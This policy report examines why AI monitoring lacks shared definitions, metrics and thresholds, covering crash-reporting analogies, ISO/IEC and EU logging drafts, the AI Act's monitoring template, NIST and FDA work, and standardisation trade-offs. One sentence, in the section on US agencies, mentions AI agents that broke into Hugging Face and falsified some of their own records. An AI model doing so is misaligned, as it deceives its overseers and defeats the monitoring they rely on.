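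A change in the reporting threshold can look like a change in safety. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year over 10 million miles, and in 25 of them another vehicle hits the car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious result. The company would report 100 crashes, or ten per million miles, under the old order and 75, or 7.5 per million miles, under the new one. A newspaper could then report a 25% improvement even though the cars drive the same way as before.

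NHTSA has not published a count that isolates this effect, but it expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes of automated driving systems, of which 2,615, or 48%, belong to the less serious monthly group. Raising the $1,000 limit could therefore cut the total considerably. If the limit stays the same, more small collisions will exceed it as repairs become more expensive.

The data collected under the order also cannot be used to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that publishes the data, notes that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. It also warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. Some companies have also classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. The data can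 serve its purpose of prompting investigations into possible defects, but ranking manufacturers by number of crashes would be misleading.

NHTSA asked for comments on the order in March 2026 and received 14, some of which proposed changing the definitions of "crash" and "notice". In May it decided to keep the order unchanged. A further change may come from a separate plan, listed on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, to identify measures that "predict and track safety outcomes" for automated driving.

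### Which conditions general-purpose AI meets

Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these systems. The table compares the systems with general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot or an agent that people use for many kinds of work. The assessments are judgements based on a few cases.

| Condition | Medicines | Disengagements | Federal crash reports | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
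| An observable event | Usually | Only in part | Yes | For some actions, but rarely for bad advice |
| A duty to report | For manufacturers; many doctors report voluntarily | Yes | Yes | Only for narrow classes of event |
| A body that maintains the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | None whose terms companies generally have to use |
| A known denominator | Estimates from sales or prescriptions | Yes, test miles | No | Suppliers know some of it, but seldom have to report it |

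Disengagements met every condition except the first, and still gave an unreliable ranking. This suggests that having an observable event matters more than precise mileage or a legal duty to report. Reports on medicines and crashes can reveal dangers without a complete denominator, which is essential for comparing rates but less so for noticing that something unusual has happened.

General-purpose AI meets the first condition unevenly. An agent that deletes a database or makes a payment leaves evidence that others can check. A chatbot that gives a tenant a plausible but wrong answer about their rights may leave none, because the tenant may never discover the mistake. Recording every bad outcome that follows the use of AI, as medicine does with drugs, would avoid arguments about cause. But it would also collect an enormous number of coincidences, because people may consult a chatbot about almost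 anything, whereas they take most medicines for a specific illness, often under a doctor's care.

Reporting laws in California and the EU cover little of this, because they are mostly limited to severe harms or high-risk systems. For example, no mandatory scheme would normally require a company to report a wrong answer about a tenancy. The OECD also has definitions, but companies can ignore them.

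The denominator of a failure rate is partly available for AI systems, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can count requests. The right unit is less clear. An agent might make 200 calls to a model to complete one task, so one failure could mean a failure rate of one in 200 calls or one in one task. Developers of open-weight models usually don't even know the number of calls.

Disproportionality analysis also depends on the product staying the same, which general-purpose AI does not. A tablet of drug X normally contains the same substance from year to year, but a supplier may update an AI model without changing its name. Suppose "model X" replaces drug X in the earlier example, and the event is an unauthorised payment. Such payments are mentioned in 1% of 1,000 reports about the old version and 4% of 1,000 reports about the new one. If the database records only the name, the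 ratio is about 2.5 instead of 4.1, and an investigator cannot tell that the update caused the problem. NHTSA's crash form has a field for the version of the driving system, and a database of AI incidents would need to record the model's version too.

A company that uses AI for one well-defined task is in a better position. The airline in the earlier examples could count refunds that its agent issued without a required approval. These refunds appear in the payment records, and the total number of refunds is the denominator. Other airlines could adopt the same definition if their approval rules were similar. But the count would miss every refund that the agent wrongly refused, because a refusal creates no payment record, so the airline would still need staff to check a sample of refusals.

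## How definitions are being standardised, and how far each effort has got

Several airlines that want to count unapproved refunds the same way can agree on a definition among themselves, but one that regulators and auditors in many countries can rely on usually has to go through a standards body or a government agency, which takes years. By December 2026 these bodies had defined many of the terms that monitoring depends on and described how companies should organise the work. But none of the main efforts had set a metric for deployed AI systems in general, or a threshold at which a company must act.

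### From a registered project to a final draft

The standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, is an example of formal standardisation. ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and the IEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering. They write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which is open to any interested national body. Companies do not vote, so a company that wants to change a draft has to persuade the committee in its own country, which sends in comments and casts a single national vote.

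| Date | Step for ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | SC 42 registers the project |
| 11 October 2024 | SC 42 changes the scope |
| 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 | National bodies vote on the draft |
| By 5 June 2026 | The text reaches the final-draft stage |
| 14 June 2027 | Planned publication of the European version |

ISO (2026) describes the stages of drafting a standard in its monthly update. The experts on a committee first study a committee draft. Once they reach consensus, national bodies vote on a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. They then vote on a final draft under the same rule. If 30 bodies vote, eight can block a draft by voting against it.

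National bodies often consult the public before they vote. In Lithuania, people could comment on the CEN-CENELEC version of the logging draft from 28 November 2025 to 25 January 2026. The national body then had about two weeks to decide its position before the international vote closed.

Consensus in this setting means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on an important point from any major group concerned. It does not require unanimity. For example, the resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) from a meeting in Versailles record that the subcommittee supported giving another project, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, nine more months, even though the United Kingdom objected. The extension moved the project's planned publication to 30 April 2027.

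At the same meeting SC 42 changed the scope of the logging project, and successive versions suggest that the project became less ambitious. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the entry for the newly registered project, the standard was to describe capabilities, requirements "and a supporting information model". An information model specifies which pieces of data a log contains and how they fit together, so it would do more than the other parts to let two companies combine their logs. The October 2024 version was to include "requirements and guidance" on such a model. In the draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated a year later, the scope mentions only capabilities and requirements, and the model has moved to an annex marked "informative", which means that following it is optional.

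The standard's current stage is harder to establish. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO's July lists of final drafts sent out for a vote and of newly published standards do not include it. In mid-November the German edition of the CEN-CENELEC text was still listed as a project based on the final draft, although its title already carried the year 2026. It is therefore safest to describe the standard as a final draft close to publication. If the European version appears on the planned date, it will have taken 39 months from registration.

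The organisations have also had to standardise their own procedures. ISO, the IEC and the joint committee above SC 42 each had its own supplement to the shared rulebook. In *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, Rossi (2026), a director at ISO, announced that one edition would replace all of them on 5 October 2026, partly to remove inconsistencies.

### How a European standard gains legal force

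European standards go through similar stages, but those that support a law have an extra one at the end:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for a standard that supports a particular law.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. Its number begins with "prEN" when it goes to national bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and with "FprEN" once it is a final draft.
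3. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard, and every member must adopt it as a national standard without changing it.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does a company that follows it gain a presumption that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company can comply with the AI Act another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough.

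Smith explains that Europe needs two documents on logging because ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. This division follows the Vienna Agreement, in operation since 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. ISO takes the lead where experts already agree on the problem, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result. An annex to the European text lists which of the Act's requirements each part is meant to cover.

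The European standard is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the scheduled date of 12 February 2025. The draft went to the standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. The Act's first duties for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If the standard is published on schedule, developers would have six months to apply it before those duties begin. They would have less time to apply it with a presumption of compliance, because the Commission must cite the standard first.

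That schedule also depends on other unfinished documents. To apply prEN 18229-1, a developer needs ISO/IEC 24970 and two other European standards, one on risk management and one on quality management. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish its version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027, two weeks after the standard that relies on it. The planned dates are probably provisional, so the two-week gap may not matter much, but a long delay to any of the four standards would affect the others. The logging draft's definition of "harm", for example, comes from the unfinished risk management standard.

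The two logging texts use different terms for the parties involved. The international draft refers to an "AI user", an organisation "or entity that uses AI products or services". The European draft takes "deployer" from the Act, whose definition excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. When a passenger asks the airline's assistant for a refund, only the airline is the deployer. Under the international draft, the passenger could arguably be an AI user too, which could matter because that draft has a clause on AI users' access to logs.

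The European draft also slightly changes some of the Act's definitions. One harmless change replaces "may" with "can" in the definition of an AI system, because "may" has a special meaning in standards. Less helpfully, one note refers to "post-market surveillance" while a later heading uses the Act's term, "post-market monitoring", an inconsistency of the kind an enquiry is partly meant to catch.

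### Terms, processes, metrics and thresholds

A standard can set a term, a process, a metric or a threshold, but only some of these make results comparable. For the airline's refunds, a *term* would define a decision as wrong if it contradicts the airline's published rules. A *process* would require the airline to check decisions regularly and make somebody responsible for the results. A *metric* would be the share of wrong decisions in a random weekly sample. A *threshold* would require an investigation when that share goes above 8%. If two airlines share only the term and the process, they can still publish figures that aren't comparable.

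ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is the general vocabulary standard for AI, and SC 42 later began an amendment to cover generative AI. Other standards can reuse its definitions instead of defining the basic terms again. The logging draft, for instance, takes its definitions of "model" and "stakeholder" from ISO/IEC 22989. The vocabulary standard does not contain metrics or thresholds.

SC 42 has not settled on one meaning of "monitoring". ISO/IEC 42001, its 2023 standard on managing AI, defines monitoring as determining the status of a system, a process or an activity, which is the wording common to ISO's management standards. SC 42's draft standard on logging takes its definition of "organization" from ISO/IEC 42001 but gives monitoring a new definition, "ongoing observation and assessment". A bank that examines its credit model once a year is monitoring it under the first definition, but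 may not be under the second.

The European logging draft does not define monitoring, although one of its main purposes is to support monitoring by developers and deployers. It defines "performance", in the Act's words, as the ability of a system "to achieve its intended purpose", but gives no metric for it. A lender could measure that ability by how many defaults the system predicts, how much money it saves or how fairly it treats applicants, and a system could easily improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

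**Management duties.** ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide for itself what to monitor, by which methods and when, and then to evaluate the results. In the earlier example, one insurer investigates when 4% of decisions are wrong and the other when 8% are, and both could meet the standard. A certificate would be reasonable evidence that an insurer has a policy and follows it, but very weak evidence of how well its system works.

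The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 has been at the enquiry stage since November 2025. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) gives the planned publication date as 11 January 2028, almost six weeks after the first high-risk duties take effect. The delay is less important because JTC 21 is writing a separate standard, FprEN 18286, on quality management for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC placed post-market monitoring under quality management, so developers can look to FprEN 18286 for the process needed to meet Article 72. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the Act's requirements.

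The two draft logging standards define terms, including the kinds of event to record, and a process for deciding which ones matter, but they set no required failure rate or limit on drift. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists the European draft's subjects, which include what a developer must write about logging in the instructions for use. This could help deployers, who otherwise have to work out for themselves what a supplier's logs contain.

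SC 42 is working on measurement, but mostly through documents that carry less weight than a full standard. In July 2026 ISO published an overview of benchmarking the quality characteristics of AI systems as a technical report, a type of document that imposes no requirements. National bodies also had until 24 September to vote on a draft technical specification on verifying and validating AI systems. Technical specifications can contain requirements, but committees often choose them for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. Both documents concern the assessment of AI systems in general, so any metrics they establish would still have to be adapted to live use, where there are few known correct answers to check outputs against.

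### The EU's template for monitoring plans

The AI Act originally went further than any of these standards by calling for a common template in law. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to write a post-market monitoring plan. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of the elements to include.

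In November 2025, less than three months before that deadline, the Commission proposed replacing the binding template with guidance that would include a template optional for developers. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The version the EU adopted in 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish a template.

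The new timetable leaves developers less time. Under the original Act, they would have had the template six months before the duty began on 2 August 2026. Now they may receive it three months or less before the new start date, 2 December 2027. A developer that waits for the template would have to choose metrics, arrange for data from its customers and set baselines in that time. Setting a baseline can take weeks (the airline's took four), and a lender that wants to count defaults over 12 months could not finish in time.

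The better reading is that Article 72 and the duty to report serious incidents in Article 73 have no practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. Both duties are in Chapter IX of the Act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the part of Chapter III that contains those rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

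How much the template achieves will depend on how specific it is. A template with only a heading for "performance indicators" would standardise little more than the layout of plans. If it required every developer to state a metric, its formula, the baseline and the threshold, companies could still choose different ones, but an authority could quickly see which plans it can compare. Similarly, the Commission published a draft form for reporting incidents in September 2025, with its draft guidance on Article 73. A shared form makes reports easier to compare, though companies may still disagree about which events to report.

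### Medical devices

Medical device regulators began earlier. In 2022, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the US, EU and Japanese authorities, published a list of key terms for devices that use machine learning. The terms include "bias" and "continuous learning", and manufacturers that sell in several countries benefit if each regulator uses them in the same way. The list defines bias but does not specify how to measure it or how much is acceptable.

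In January 2025 the forum added ten principles of good practice. The last is that manufacturers should monitor the performance of deployed models and manage the risks of retraining them. For example, a hospital might retrain a model on recent patients to correct a decline in performance, and find that it now works less well on a group that was rare in the recent data. The principle describes a process and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to each manufacturer and regulator.

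In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which metrics organisations use, where they get their data, what signs lead them to investigate, and how they respond. The agency said the request was not guidance and did not propose a policy. It accepted comments until 1 December 2025.

The FDA has authorised AI devices since 1995, yet in 2025 it was still asking hospitals and manufacturers which measures worked. This agrees with the findings of NIST's survey that year. The comments may shape later guidance, but the request for comment does not itself set a common metric.

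### What US agencies have done since the survey

NIST published its general, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before it carried out the survey. In the framework, NIST asks organisations to monitor systems in use and to carry out plans for monitoring after deployment. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework lets organisations choose their own measures. Since the survey appeared in March 2026, NIST has published several more documents, mostly on related subjects.

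The most relevant effort is probably the October guidance on incidents by NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines an "SI control incident", and its ten practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and validating and securing the monitors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed why monitors need securing when they falsified some of their own records. An airline with a refund assistant could follow both processes, but they would not help it choose a baseline.

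After its May workshop on incidents, NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, in addition to its planned work on monitoring. It may also write new material to help model developers prepare for incidents.

NIST has come closest to a full vocabulary in its work on attacks on machine learning. Its bulletin of 9 November, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), announces a draft that defines terms for these attacks and the defences against them, with a focus on agents. NIST's experts reviewed the literature, consulted specialists, and arranged the concepts in a hierarchy that includes the type of learning method, the stage at which an attack happens, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST intends the draft, which has a glossary, to inform other standards. Comments are open until 18 December.

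Monitoring has no equivalent, although the survey's six categories could serve as the top level of one. NIST would still have to define more specific terms, such as "drift", "baseline" and "degradation". That may be harder than defining attacks, because researchers and industries already use these words in conflicting ways.

On 24 November NIST also asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means how much AI increases what people can do. The draft covers evaluation, not monitoring, but it shows that the centre behind the survey is working on several subjects at once.

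Bank regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk left out generative AI and agents, so banks had no official description of what monitoring them should involve. The OCC (2026), one of those regulators, has since published a framework for bank examiners. It covers the ordinary business use of AI, including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. It includes a section on performance monitoring, a method for sorting systems into tiers by risk, and its own list of definitions. This partly fills the gap, since banks can learn from it what to expect in an inspection, but they are not required to follow it. Banks that work with European standards also have another set of definitions to reconcile.

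### What a company can follow today

The table shows what each document fixes, as of early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Terms | Process | Metrics or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published in 2022 | General AI vocabulary | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023; European adoption at enquiry | Management terms, including "monitoring" | Yes | The organisation chooses |
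| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging terms, including "monitoring" | Yes, for logging | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry since May 2026 | Terms from the AI Act, and "event" | Yes, for logging | No |
| EU template for monitoring plans | Due by September 2027 | Not yet known | Will set out the plan | Not yet known |
| IMDRF key terms | Published in 2022 | Terms for medical devices | No | No |
| IMDRF good-practice principles | Published in 2025 | No | Yes, in outline | No |
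| FDA request for comment | Closed in December 2025 | No | No | Asked about both |
| US agencies' practices on incidents | Published in October 2026, voluntary | Incident terms | Yes | No |
| NIST terminology of attacks | Draft, open for comment | Terms for attacks and defences | No | No |

The empty last column has practical consequences. Suppose two companies each sell a credit-scoring system to ten banks and follow every relevant document in the table. Both also decide to investigate whenever the actual default rate exceeds the forecast by more than one percentage point.

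The first company applies this rule to each bank separately, and the second applies it to all ten together. With the default figures from the earlier credit-scoring example, the first company would investigate the bank two points above its forecast, while the second would see a gap of only 0.2 points and do nothing. To prevent this difference, a standard would have to specify which borrowers the rate covers, as well as the formula and the limit.

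## Why agreement is hard, and the case against standardising too early

Practitioners and researchers object that a detailed standard would not suit every field and might be out of date by the time a committee approved it. For example, a rule that fixed the borrowers, the formula and the limit for credit scores would be no use to a hospital. They also raise objections about privacy, legal risk, gaming and influence. Most of these objections are to particular kinds of standard, and only some are reasons to wait.

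### Different uses need different metrics

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour. Doctors want to know its sensitivity, the share of tumours it finds. Overall accuracy would mislead them, because a tool that never reported a tumour would still be right about 99% of the scans. A coding agent that completed 99% of its tasks correctly would be excellent. But sensitivity has no clear meaning for the agent, because a programming task has no fixed list of things to find and may have many correct solutions. Engineers might instead count how many of the agent's changes they later have to undo.

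Rao and colleagues list this dependence on use among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant complained that "non-standardized logic for generating metrics across use cases" made it hard to build a shared monitoring platform. The survey also cites researchers who question whether a system has to work for every input. A refund assistant that handles only simple requests and passes the rest to staff may be worth having, but it would score badly on a metric that counted every transfer as a failure.

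The argument rules out a universal metric, but it is much weaker against a shared metric for one kind of work. In the earlier example of three suppliers whose tools look for tumours, the work did not require them to count errors in three different ways.

### Technology changes faster than standards

Rao and colleagues quote Manheim and colleagues, who consider standards written today "unlikely to be sufficient in a year" because developers release models into conditions that change quickly. The logging standard, by comparison, will have taken 39 months if it appears on schedule. Workshop participants said deployers face the same problem, because suppliers keep adding features to existing products and the deployer has to work out how to monitor each one.

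*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers some support for the case against standardising too early. It finds that existing standards for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems because they were largely developed before general-purpose AI emerged. It also finds no stable scientific consensus on the newer systems.

Manheim and colleagues made their forecast by mid-2025, so it can be roughly compared with events. SC 42 has had to start amending its 2022 vocabulary to cover generative AI, and OpenTelemetry has already renamed some of its fields. But the main definitions in medicine safety date from 1994 and are still in force. The forecast seems right about metrics and technical formats, which depend on how systems work. It is less convincing for a word like "baseline", which means the same thing for a credit score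 and an agent.

Regular revision is the obvious remedy. The medical dictionary MedDRA, for example, has a new version twice a year. NIST (2026) favours a similar approach to AI security and announced a mathematical proof supporting a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model.

Revising a standard's definitions can make new figures impossible to compare with those from earlier years, as happens when NHTSA changes which crashes companies must report. A standard can limit this problem by requiring companies to report figures under both the old and new definitions for one reporting period.

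### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring a chatbot often means reading users' messages, some of which are about their mental health. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and the company may also have promised its business customers not to share their data.

The time and details of an event can identify a person even after names are removed. Suppose an airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, spread evenly over 24 hours and 100 routes. An incident report that gives the day, hour and route would match only about four of them. Somebody who knew a colleague had flown that route could probably pick out the colleague's conversation.

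Companies can protect users' privacy by sharing totals instead of conversations. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, reports only aggregated patterns, and its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. A regulator that receives only totals cannot reclassify the cases behind them, so companies that can share nothing else have to agree on what to count before they start counting. Privacy therefore makes common definitions more necessary, even though it limits what a standard can demand.

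Trade secrets are a similar obstacle. Workshop participants told NIST that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A failure rate on its own reveals little about how a model works, but the number of requests behind it can show competitors how much business a company does. Companies could give such figures to a regulator in confidence, but then customers and researchers would be unable to check them.

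### A clear definition can create a legal duty

While "incident" is vague, a company can call a failure "unexpected behaviour" and carry on. Once a law defines the word and sets a deadline for reporting, someone has to decide whether the failure qualifies, and a court may later read the record of that decision. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described a lack of incentives to report incidents. One added that some organisations have reasons to "shield from disclosure" information that would help society but harm the organisation. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody has measured how often companies act this way, but the incentive is plausible. A company that expects a definition to cost it money can argue for a vaguer one or look less hard for failures.

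Careful drafting can reduce what a company gains by avoiding finding out about problems. The US order on car crashes, for example, treats even an unverified complaint as notice of a crash. Clear definitions also protect companies, because under a vague rule they cannot be sure they have complied. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, which gives it a direct incentive to accept the standard's definitions.

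Another participant pointed out that developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. This is partly an argument for common definitions, because a hospital can hardly pay extra for the better-monitored of two products if it cannot tell which one that is.

### When a metric becomes a target

Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law. In the version Rao and colleagues quote, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, a number that used to indicate quality stops doing so when people work to improve the number itself.

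Suppose an airline tracks the share of conversations that its assistant finishes without a transfer to staff. At first this is a fair sign of quality, because passengers ask for a person when the assistant does badly. The share is 80%, and the assistant and the staff each get 95% of their cases right. Managers then set a target of 90% for the share, and the team meets it by making the button for reaching a person harder to find. The assistant now handles an extra 100 difficult cases in every 1,000 and gets half of them wrong.

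| Per 1,000 conversations | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without a transfer (the metric) | 800 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions by the assistant | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions by staff | 10 | 5 |
| All wrong decisions | 50 | 95 |

The metric has improved by ten percentage points while the number of wrong decisions has almost doubled.

A standard could make this worse by pressuring every company to improve the same number. But companies also set targets for their private metrics, and outsiders cannot see the results. The best protection is probably a second measure that is harder to manipulate. If people with no stake in the target rechecked a random sample of 400 conversations, they would find about 9.5% wrong instead of 5%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

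Such checks are expensive because finding wrong decisions takes staff time. This leads to a related problem that participants mentioned, the "streetlight effect", which is the tendency to search where data is already plentiful. Software counts transfers automatically, so a committee that wanted a metric quickly would be tempted to measure transfers instead of wrong decisions.

### Who writes the standards

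*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes decisions at most standards bodies as "industry-led and consensus-driven". It also points out that a voluntary standard can become binding if lawmakers refer to it. In the EU, harmonised standards carry legal weight, so it matters who sits on JTC 21, the committee that drafts them.

The committee does not publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The count misses anyone who does not advertise their role, so the percentages are rough. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also describes the membership as largely from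 industry, and the European Commission told the campaigners that industry is the majority.

Taking part in standard-setting costs money and takes time. Experts usually join through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee, and a company with branches in several countries can join several bodies. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". According to *Regulating AI Agents*, academics and civil society seldom take part because they lack resources or do not know they can. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that the resulting standards may favour large companies over citizens and small businesses.

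Companies do not vote on the final text, but their experts can influence it much earlier. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, told the campaigners that drafts often begin with an open call for contributions, so a company with a ready-made internal policy can shape the draft from the start. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests, a supplier could propose counting only the searches that failed after a retry. Its failure rate would then be 2.0%, compared with 7.0% if the standard counted every request that did not get a correct decision.

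The Commission replies that standards are highly technical and should take input from industry, and that civil society has more experts in this process than in those for other safety laws. The first point is right about many subjects, since engineers who run AI systems know what a log can record and what it costs to keep. But they have no special knowledge of how many wrongful refusals passengers should have to accept. Industry's influence is therefore less worrying in a standard on log formats than in one that sets thresholds.

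Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. That preference may help to explain why the current drafts contain no thresholds.

The academics Yeung and Shaw want the Commission itself to oversee the rules for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The rules would take the form of "common specifications", which *Regulating AI Agents* notes the Commission may currently issue only if standardisation fails. The change would make a public body answerable for the result, though the Commission would presumably still have to get much of its technical advice from the same companies.

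Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the EU's Ombudsman about how the Commission ensures transparency in this process. The Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which calls transparency a key principle for standards organisations. The European Ombudsman's case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports a finding of no maladministration on 25 November 2026, but that finding does not change who can afford to take part.

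### A term changed by executive order

Governments can also change a term without consulting any committee. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes the order's policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" since July 2025.

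Official documents changed quickly. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI had its new title, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the day after the order. The State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). NASA is changing its digital systems as well as its communications (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0".

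Federal agencies have not fully switched from "AI" to "superintelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department page. An Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still used the term "AI" in half of the 12 projects it listed.

The order borrows the definition of AI from an existing federal law rather than creating a new technical category. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A bank's conventional credit-scoring model makes predictions, so it now counts as "super intelligence" in federal documents. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A risk manager who sees guidance on "SI control incidents" could reasonably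 assume it doesn't apply to the agents their company already uses.

Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing regulations and contracts do not need rewriting, so organisations will have to manage two vocabularies. While the order's definition stands, one line in a glossary is enough to connect them. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress adopted a narrower definition, old and new documents would no longer cover the same systems.

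California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A developer might therefore have to describe the same event as an "AI incident" to the state and an "SI incident" to federal agencies.

### Standardise now or wait

Standardising too early can make a weak measure hard to remove, because companies build software, contracts and years of records around it. California kept requiring disengagement reports for 12 years, and banks still use the 1994 cut-offs for the population stability index. The risk is greater for general-purpose AI if Ziosi and colleagues are right that scientists have not yet reached a stable consensus.

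The case against waiting to standardise is that companies keep measuring in the meantime. Each one chooses its own definition of success. Outsiders have had no say in that choice, which can become as hard to change as an official standard. One participant at NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

A simple model with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose 1,000 serious failures happen each year for five years. Companies' own metrics catch 40% of them, a standard available now would catch 60%, and in two years researchers will develop a metric that catches 80%.

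| Choice | Failures caught in five years |
|---|---|
| Wait two years, then adopt the better metric at once | 3,200 |
| Standardise now and never revise | 3,000 |
| Standardise now and switch after three years | 3,400 |
| Wait, but take 39 months to standardise the better metric | 2,000 |

Standardising now beats the first option if the switch comes within four years. The case for waiting therefore holds only if replacing a standard takes much longer than adopting the first one. It may, because companies must undo earlier work before they can switch. But if the replacement also takes 39 months, waiting is the worst choice in the table. The model leaves out the harm a bad metric can do, as the airline's target did. A standard that caught fewer failures than companies' own metrics would be worse than none.

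Ziosi and colleagues warn that uncoordinated efforts could duplicate work and create confusion about what applies where, and they do not argue for waiting. They also sort unsolved problems into those caused by a lack of scientific consensus, by a conflict with established frameworks, or by poor implementation despite consensus.

Their paper does not cover monitoring, but the distinction is useful there too. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure drift in free text, so a fixed limit would be premature. Definitions of "incident" conflict, and more research will not settle which one a law should use. Statisticians agree that a percentage from a sample means little without the sample's size, so there is no reason to delay a rule requiring companies to publish that size.

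### Three intermediate proposals

One option is for everyone to share the meanings of a few words, such as "baseline", "threshold" and "incident", while each industry chooses its own metrics. NIST's risk framework already describes "use-case profiles", which adapt general guidance to fields such as finance or healthcare. The EU has made less progress on sector-specific metrics. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission's request to JTC 21 covered only "horizontal" standards, which apply across all sectors. General-purpose systems are hard to assign to a sector. If a bank's chatbot answers a question about health insurance, it is unclear whether its errors belong under banking, insurance or health.

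**Tables that translate between existing terms.** Nobody would have to give up a definition. European harmonised standards already do something similar, with an annex that matches each part of the standard to a legal requirement. A table for monitoring might begin like this:

| Term | Compared with | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" (US order) | "Artificial intelligence" (US law) | Same systems |
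| "Concept drift" (Gama and colleagues) | "Data shift" (Dolin and colleagues) | Same changes |
| "Concept drift" (Dolin and colleagues) | "Concept drift" (Gama and colleagues) | Narrower |
| "Post-market monitoring" (EU AI Act) | "Ongoing monitoring" (US bank guidance) | Similar activity, but a different organisation is responsible |
| "AI incident" (OECD) | "SI control incident" (US agencies) | Overlap, and each includes events that the other leaves out |

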